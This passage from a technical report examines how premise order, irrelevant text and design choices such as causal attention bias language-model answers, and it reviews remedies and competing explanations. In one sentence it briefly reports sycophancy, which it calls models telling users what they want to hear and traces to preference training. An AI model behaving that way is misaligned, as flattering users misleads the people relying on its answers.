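| | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 6 + 2 = 8 | 7 | A |
| B first | 6 | 7 + 2 = 9 | B |
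| **Average** | **7** | **8** | **B** |

The averages differ by 1 point, as the scores would without the bonus. Averaging works here because both answers get the same bonus for coming first. If A gained 3 points from coming first and B only 1, both averages would be 7.5 and would not show which answer was better.

Averaging also requires the judge to give scores. If the judge only names a winner and its choice changes with the order, each answer gets one vote. The tie shows that order affected the judgement, but not which answer is better.

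With two options, two calls to the model cover both orders. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five of those are enough to put each option in each position once. Those five don't cancel every order effect, since an option may also look better or worse depending on what comes just before it.

Paruchuri and colleagues compared several policies across 26 sets of results, mostly from the Gemini models:

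| Policy | Calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Use one order | 1 | 62.9% |
| Use two orders and answer only if they agree | 2 | 64.8% of those given |
| Take a majority vote over three orders | 3 | 64.8% |
| Take a majority vote over six orders | 6 | 64.0% |

Voting therefore improved accuracy very little for the extra runs it needed. The two-order policy looks equally good, but it left about a fifth of the questions for a person or another system to answer. It is more useful as a warning that an answer may depend on order. On text questions, it caught between 47% and 80% of the items whose answers changed across six orders. But neither voting nor checking for agreement will reveal a mistake that a model makes in every order.

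### Training on reordered or distracting material

Developers can also change the model itself, for example by training it on many orderings of the same problem, all with the same answer, so that order no longer helps predict the answer. Tao cites 2025 work by He and colleagues in which this kind of training improved reasoning. The training requires access to the model's parameters, and someone has to check that each new order leaves the answer unchanged. Reordering can change a problem's meaning, as it did in the maths problem where "They" then seemed to refer to yellow bumper cars.

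Training can also do harm. Lee and colleagues tried to make models less distractible, using problems with and without irrelevant text. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate sample answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewarded it for correct answers and, in one version, also for picking out the useful information in its reasoning. These are the ordinary averages of the 11 test scores for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

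| Remedy | Unrelated document | Unrelated conversation | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| Prompting | 46.6% | 42.8% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 31.9% | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| Reward for correct answers | 47.7% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Reward for answers and useful information | 51.0% | 47.5% | 42.9% |

Prompting made almost no difference, and fine-tuning lowered the averages by 9 to 17 points. The researchers say fine-tuning often made models lose abilities they had before. Rewarding the model for finding useful information worked best, but the tests don't show whether this also makes a model less sensitive to order.

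### Designs that ignore order

A more radical solution is to modify the model so that the order of items in a set doesn't affect it. Order normally affects a language model through the position it records for each token and through causal attention. The modified model can give every item the same starting position and stop the items from drawing on one another, while still letting the question that follows draw on all of them. Swapping two items then changes nothing except perhaps the rounding in the arithmetic.

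Tao mentions one such method, Set-Based Prompting, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that changes to training or design are more promising than changes to prompts, but they tested neither.

Such a design guarantees the same answer in every order, which no prompt can do. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to mark which parts of the input are unordered. The three premises of the height puzzle are unordered, but the events of a story usually aren't. The model also can't interpret one item in light of another. The guarantee covers only consistency, so the answer could still be wrong in every order, and a distractor could still mislead the model.

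### Do reasoning models still need the help?

Models that reason before answering seem to do some of this reorganising themselves. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped significantly in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. They had expected this, because the reasoning often begins by restating parts of the question.

Reasoning also partly protects models against irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. Average accuracy barely changed, but only because a model did worse on some questions and better on others. They measured how much the success rate on each question changed in either direction, after subtracting an estimate of random variation. For GPT-4.1 on one set of questions, the average change was 4.3 percentage points without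 reasoning and 1.3 with chain of thought. On the 10% of questions with the largest losses, the loss fell from 19.7 points to 6.4.

Even low reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the losses on its worst-affected questions. At high effort, the model rarely miscalculated but sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Deleting the irrelevant text could therefore still help on some questions.

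Sentence order can affect reasoning models too. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that shuffling the sentences in puzzles about family relationships lowered the score of QwQ, the reasoning model from the negotiation experiments, by 6.7 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in seating puzzles lowered its score from 17.7% to 14.0%. Random variation could explain part of these drops.

The rewriting test on Gemini-Pro is the most direct evidence that a reorganised prompt can still help a reasoning model. Rewriting the medical passages made the model's answers more consistent, even though it could use up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Gemini-Flash had the same allowance and didn't benefit. COP still needs to be tested on reasoning models, because Liu and colleagues ran it on models without extended reasoning. A useful test would compare a current reasoning model's answers to the original prompt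 and a reorganised one, with the same total number of tokens for each.

### Notes that models write

A chain of thought is a kind of note, but the model can normally still see everything else as well. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested having the model work from selected passages and its own notes instead. They divided long documents into numbered sections of about 2,000 tokens. To find out how long a company took to go public, for example, the model names the section with the founding date and copies out "2003", then finds the section with the year it went public and copies out "2011". Finally, it hides the whole document and calculates 2011 − 2003 = 8 from its notes.

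The researchers compared this with ordinary prompting and with a version that used the same note format but hid nothing. They kept extended reasoning off because the models did not follow the format when it was on.

| Model and type of question | Ordinary prompt | Notes, nothing hidden | Notes, other text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, one passage needed | 92.6% | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B, several passages needed | 74.2% | 75.1% | 71.7% |
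| Qwen-3.6-27B, one passage needed | 91.9% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, several passages needed | 71.0% | 69.1% | 66.1% |

Writing notes barely changed accuracy, and hiding the other text lowered it slightly, mostly on questions that needed several passages. The benefit was efficiency, with Gemma processing 46% fewer tokens while writing its answers and Qwen 20% fewer. These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the main comparison left out six collections on which it lost accuracy or did not reduce the tokens processed.

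Notes could matter more for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as search engines and calculators, because they often have to use something they found many steps earlier. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether written notes protect agents from disorder or distraction. Lee and colleagues found that tools improved models' results on clean problems, but when the prompt contained irrelevant text, models with tools did worse than the same models without them. They suggest that the agents relied on what their tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. A written note could spread mistakes in the same way if an agent records an irrelevant fact as important and later relies on it without checking the source.

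## Whether models get these biases from human text or from their design

A remedy can reduce a bias without showing where it came from. Researchers have offered four explanations for why language models have biases that resemble human ones, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | A model trained on text without the bias won't have it, whatever the model's design. |
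| Left-to-right design | The bias appears even without human text, and shrinks in models that can also draw on later words. |
| Training on human preferences | The bias is weaker before this training than after it. |
| A limit on all step-by-step reasoning | People and models share the bias because both take in information piece by piece, and no training can remove it. |

A bias can also come from both the model's design and its training text. The design might make the bias easy to learn, for example, while the text determines how strong it becomes.

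### A passage that comes too late

The most detailed evidence about design comes from multiple-choice reading tests. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave four such tests to 21 models with causal attention and 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options and 54.5% when it came after them, a gap of 14.7 percentage points.

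Ok and Lee attribute the gap to causal attention. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers using only that token and earlier ones. Suppose the options are "Ruth" and "Jack", and a passage about their heights follows. The numbers for "Ruth" will be the same whether the passage makes her the tallest or the shortest. The model can use those numbers when it processes later tokens but can't change them, so it has to match the options to the passage at the last step. If the passage comes first, the numbers for "Ruth" can already reflect her height.

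Removing the passage altogether gave nearly the same accuracy as putting it last, which suggests that the models hardly used it there.

The researchers tested two other explanations. One was that models do badly when the passage comes last because they have rarely seen that order. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample requests and responses, uses mostly passage-first examples, so it should widen the gap if this explanation is right. In nine pairs of models, the gap averaged 14.7 points before tuning and 14.1 after. Showing the models five solved examples with the passage last raised their accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results count against instruction data as the cause, but less against pretraining, the first and much longer stage in which a model learns to predict text, because exam papers in that text may also put the passage first.

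The results don't support the other explanation, that models forget the options while reading the passage. When asked to repeat the options, the models did so correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

### Changing what the options can draw on

Ok and Lee then intervened directly, which gives better evidence of a cause than comparing scores. When the passage came first, they blocked the options from drawing on it. They also used activation patching, copying the model's activations for the options from a passage-first run into a passage-last run. Finally, they changed only the prompt, repeating the options after the passage.

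| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first, options blocked from drawing on it | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last, options' numbers copied from a passage-first run | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Blocking lowered scores more than moving the passage did, so it can't simply have recreated the passage-last prompt. The Qwen models lost an average of 40 points, and several fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The Llama and Gemma models lost about 12 points. Blocking may have disrupted the Qwen models in some other way too. Patching also had uneven effects. On average, scores rose by 9 points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma but fell by 1 for Llama.

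Repeating the options is easier to interpret because it doesn't change the model. The model can use the passage when it processes the second copy, and all 21 models improved.

A chain of thought should help for the same reason, since its tokens come after both the options and the passage. It halved the gap to 7.5 points, but the researchers scored these answers differently, and accuracy fell in both orders. The result was clearer for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With a chain of thought, its gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0 and its accuracy rose in both orders.

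Causal attention doesn't fully explain these results. The gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A but only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but both options come before the passage, so causal attention prevents either from incorporating information from it.

Causal attention also blocks information in the better order. When the passage comes first, the model has to process it without using the question to identify what is relevant. The design therefore explains why order can matter, but not why putting the passage first works better.

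### Models that look both ways

If causal attention causes the gap, models without it should have little or no gap. Ok and Lee tested several kinds:

| Model | How it reads the prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models with causal attention | Each token draws on earlier ones | 14.7 points |
| FalconMamba-7B | Left to right, keeping a compressed running record | 18.2 points |
| Flan-T5 (encoder-decoder) | In both directions, then writes left to right | 2.3 points |
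| BERT and similar models (encoder-only) | In both directions | About 0 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | In both directions | −0.4 points |

The encoder-only result provides almost no evidence. These models scored between 21% and 24% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing, and the order of the prompt doesn't affect the accuracy of a guess. Flan-T5 is a better comparison because its largest version scored well above chance, with 77.4% when the passage came first and 76.0% when it came last. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the 21 causal models, so its design may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

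Dream comes closer to isolating the effect of design. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, often beginning with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. Each prediction can use text on both sides. Dream's developers started from the trained parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model with a gap of 16.4 points. If Qwen had picked up the gap by imitating human text, Dream should have inherited at least some of it. The developers trained Dream further, so the comparison isn't perfect, but Dream's result is hard to explain by imitation alone.

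Models that read in both directions still show some position effects. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) placed a block of 10 useful examples at different positions among 40 irrelevant ones. Dream and LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, did best when the block came just before the question and got steadily worse as it moved away. Neither showed a strong advantage for a block at the beginning. When the researchers moved the question, the best position for the useful examples moved with it, so the apparent recency effect came from closeness to the question.

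Primacy and a preference for nearby text often appear together in left-to-right models, but only primacy seems to depend on causal attention. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the preference for nearby text comes from training, because a model can usually guess a missing word from its neighbours. If so, the model has learned a real pattern in language without copying a human error.

Diffusion models also lose less accuracy when they have to give the answer before the reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid a few numbers in a long text and asked models to use them in a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B got 91.8% right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. LLaDA fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%, because it could leave the answer blank until it had worked out some of the reasoning. On school maths problems, Dream lost more accuracy than LLaDA but less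 than Qwen, perhaps because it inherited tendencies from Qwen.

LLaDA lost this advantage when the answer was about as easy to guess as the reasoning steps, and it did worse with more blanks to fill. The experiment changed the order of the output, so it doesn't show whether diffusion models are less sensitive to the order of premises.

### Position effects without human text

A more direct test of imitation is to train a model on material that contains no human reasoning. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few items remembered the latest ones best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did worst on the middle of the list, as people often do.

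The models could not have copied these patterns from human writing. Recency followed directly from a task that rewarded it. Primacy appeared even though the whole-list task treated every position equally. It depended on the model's design, since an older kind of left-to-right network also showed it but T5, which reads in both directions, did not. These were memory tasks, so they don't show that the same causes operate when a large model weighs evidence.

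Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out why causal attention favours early tokens. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and in every layer each token draws equally on itself and all earlier ones. This is where the information in the third token comes from:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
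| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

The first token gains influence because it reaches the third both directly and through the second, which has already absorbed part of it. The researchers proved that in a simplified model the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even if attention is unequal. They also trained small models on data in which the correct item was equally likely to be in any position. The models still favoured early positions, and adding layers strengthened this bias. They did worst in the middle only when the training data favoured both ends, so design and data both mattered.

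Real models don't collapse onto their first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the connections that carry each token's own numbers forward from layer to layer, which the earlier proof left out. With these connections, the collapse is no longer inevitable, and models with a realistic number of layers often favour both the start and end of the text. Some models lean towards primacy and others towards recency, according to the earlier work reviewed in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). Causal attention favours early tokens, but training and other parts of the design can outweigh this effect.

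### The argument that bias is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that primacy and anchoring are mathematically unavoidable in any model that predicts text from left to right, and that people have similar biases because they also process information in sequence. The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one.
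- No token can draw on later tokens.
- The model's output depends on both the content and the position of its tokens.

The researchers define a position's "privilege" as the total attention it receives from itself and all later positions across all layers. With four tokens, one layer and equal attention, the first position gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08, and the last gets only 1/4. They prove in a lemma that earlier positions have more privilege in every model that meets the first two assumptions.

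The lemma's proof works only if later tokens give equal attention to the two positions being compared, and the lemma is false without that condition. Suppose the second of three tokens gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, while the third gives 90% to the second and 10% to itself. The first position then has a privilege of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the second has 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. This model satisfies both assumptions but favours the second position.

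The first theorem is that for some input, changing the order changes the output. This is close to the third assumption, that position affects the output. It doesn't show primacy in the usual sense, because a model that always favoured the last item would satisfy it too.

The second theorem concerns anchoring. The researchers argue that if a model gives any attention to an irrelevant number, its answer must carry some information about that number. But later layers can cancel that information or leave it unused. Even if some of it reaches the answer, the estimate might move away from the anchor instead of towards it.

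The researchers also estimate the minimum amount of information by multiplying the number of layers, the average attention to the anchor and the information in the anchor's internal representation. For a typical model they get 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats, a unit of information. They call this a rough estimate, but it is too high for their own experiment. Each question had one high and one low anchor, and learning which one appeared provides at most 0.69 nats. The estimate also grows without limit as a model gains layers.

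The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects. Averaging a model's answers over every order of *n* items does take *n*! runs, which is 3,628,800 for ten items. But a program could instead sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them. A single run would then give the same answer whatever the original order, though the model might still favour whichever item came first in the alphabet.

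Step-by-step reasoners need not be biased. The juror who used Bayes' rule took in one piece of evidence at a time, remembered only the current odds, and reached the same answer in either order. Order also had little effect on most of the people in Sarnoff's experiment, although they saw the signals one by one.

### Whether the human data test the argument

Wu, Guo and Yiu also ran two experiments on people. In the first, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile, and saw an anchor either before or after background information. The anchor pulled their estimates more strongly when it came first. The researchers had predicted a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and reported 0.52.

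This match is weaker than it looks. The difference works out to about 0.79 from the paper's averages and spreads, and about 0.76 from its reported test statistic, both well outside the predicted range. The theory also contributes little to the prediction. The formula gives 0.05 when the researchers put in a value from language models and a human memory capacity of four items. They then multiply this by a constant based on earlier studies of anchoring in people, and that constant has to be between about 7 and 11 to produce the predicted range.

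In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a number with two or six digits. The longer number increased the advantage of an early anchor, and people with more working memory showed a smaller effect of anchor position. Limited memory would explain both findings without a theorem about attention weights. In the research on causal learning, by contrast, a second task made people rely more on recent information.

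The experiments are useful evidence about anchoring in people, but they don't test whether the bias is unavoidable. They compared two sequences and did not include a group that could see all the information at once. If the effect persisted in such a group, that would be evidence against a purely sequential explanation.

### Pretraining and later training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated when biases arise by swapping training data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. They then measured 32 biases, including anchoring and framing, by comparing answers to prompts with and without a trigger.

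Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, so pretraining clearly mattered more. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Even the pretraining groups were only loosely separated.

The experiment doesn't show that the biases came from human text. OLMo reads left to right and T5 doesn't, so a difference between them could come from the text, the design or the size. The researchers found the same pattern in tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both read left to right, so reading direction can't fully explain it. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining one design on two different collections of text, which the researchers considered too expensive.

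Tuning still had large effects on individual biases. The table gives scores for two of them before and after the models' original instruction tuning. Zero means no bias, and a positive score means a bias in the direction expected of humans. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
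| Preferring a certain outcome | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Before tuning, the scores were close to zero. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a hidden tendency from pretraining that tuning brings out. Consistent with this, most models kept the direction of their preference for certainty and their belief bias on valid arguments when tuned on the other model's data. But a score near zero could also mean that an untuned model didn't understand the task well enough to show a bias.

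Preference training is a separate stage in which people compare a model's answers and the model is rewarded for giving the kind they prefer. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to this stage. That is plausible because people may reward agreement directly. There seems to be no comparable evidence for order effects or anchoring. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data, not preference data, and Ok and Lee's pairs of models don't separate preference training from the rest of the tuning.

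### What a model's internal activity can show

Liu and colleagues, who developed the prompt-reorganising method COP, looked for signs of human-like reasoning inside Llama-2-13B-Chat. They gave the model 1,200 logic problems with the premises in proof order, out of order, or mixed with irrelevant ones, and used saliency scores to estimate how strongly one piece of text influenced another inside the model.

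The right starting premise strongly influenced the model's first reasoning step when the premises were in order, but less so when they were disordered or mixed with irrelevant ones. Each step also depended heavily on the one before it. In one example, the model invented the rule "if sb is nice then they are not young" to continue from its previous step. Irrelevant premises spread the influence more widely.

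Liu and colleagues compare a model's reliance on its previous step to inertia in human problem solving, but they have no measurements of people to support the comparison. The scores also don't show what caused the errors, because a model that starts from the wrong premise will show little influence from the right one, whatever made it choose wrongly. That reliance could come from the model's design or from human writing, in which each sentence usually follows from the last.

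Tao found that more accurate small models kept different orders of the same rules more distinct internally. Causal attention makes some difference inevitable, since the numbers a model computes for a rule depend on the rules before it. Several of the 16 models share ancestors, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent models would. The correlation can't show whether the differences help a model reason, so Tao suggests altering the order information inside a model to see whether its accuracy changes.

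Huang and colleagues did alter models' internal activity when they studied several other biases. They found patterns of activity in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B that distinguished prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts warning against it. Subtracting these patterns while the models answered reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%, so the patterns can influence behaviour. But the prompts described the shortcuts openly, for example by stating that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", so the patterns may represent advice about a bias more than the bias itself.

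The patterns in the two models were almost unrelated. Each model develops its own way of encoding information during training, so the two could have the same biases despite these different patterns. Similar patterns would not have shown that the biases came from human text, either.

### Which explanation fits which effect

Design best explains why models do worse when a passage comes after the answer options. Repeating the options reduces this effect, and Dream, which started from a left-to-right model but reads in both directions, doesn't show it. Design also explains why left-to-right models tend towards primacy, since the tendency appears even in models that weren't trained on human writing. But design doesn't determine how strong the bias is. Li and colleagues found position bias mainly in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English, even though the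 models use the same causal attention at every size and in every language.

The effect of premise order is harder to attribute to either human text or model design. Causal attention may play a role, because forward order lets a model use each premise when it processes the one that builds on it. But people also usually write proofs in forward order, so models may have seen more examples of it in training. Neither explanation easily accounts for GPT-4-turbo, which generally did better with backward order than with a random shuffle. Giving Dream and Qwen2.5-7B the same proofs in forward and shuffled order would help separate the two explanations, because the models share much of their training but only Qwen2.5-7B uses causal attention.

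Pretraining is the best-supported source of anchoring and framing biases so far, though the evidence is weak and doesn't show that human text in particular is responsible. Causal attention explains how an earlier number can affect the answer, but useful facts affect it in the same way, so this doesn't explain why a model fails to ignore a number it could recognise as irrelevant.

Distraction probably has several causes. Most textbook problems contain no irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number, for the same reason many pupils do. No experiment in this report tests this by changing how many training problems contain irrelevant numbers. Other distractions have no human counterpart. Piskorz and colleagues found that LLaDA became less accurate as they added more blanks after the question, although the blanks contained no information.
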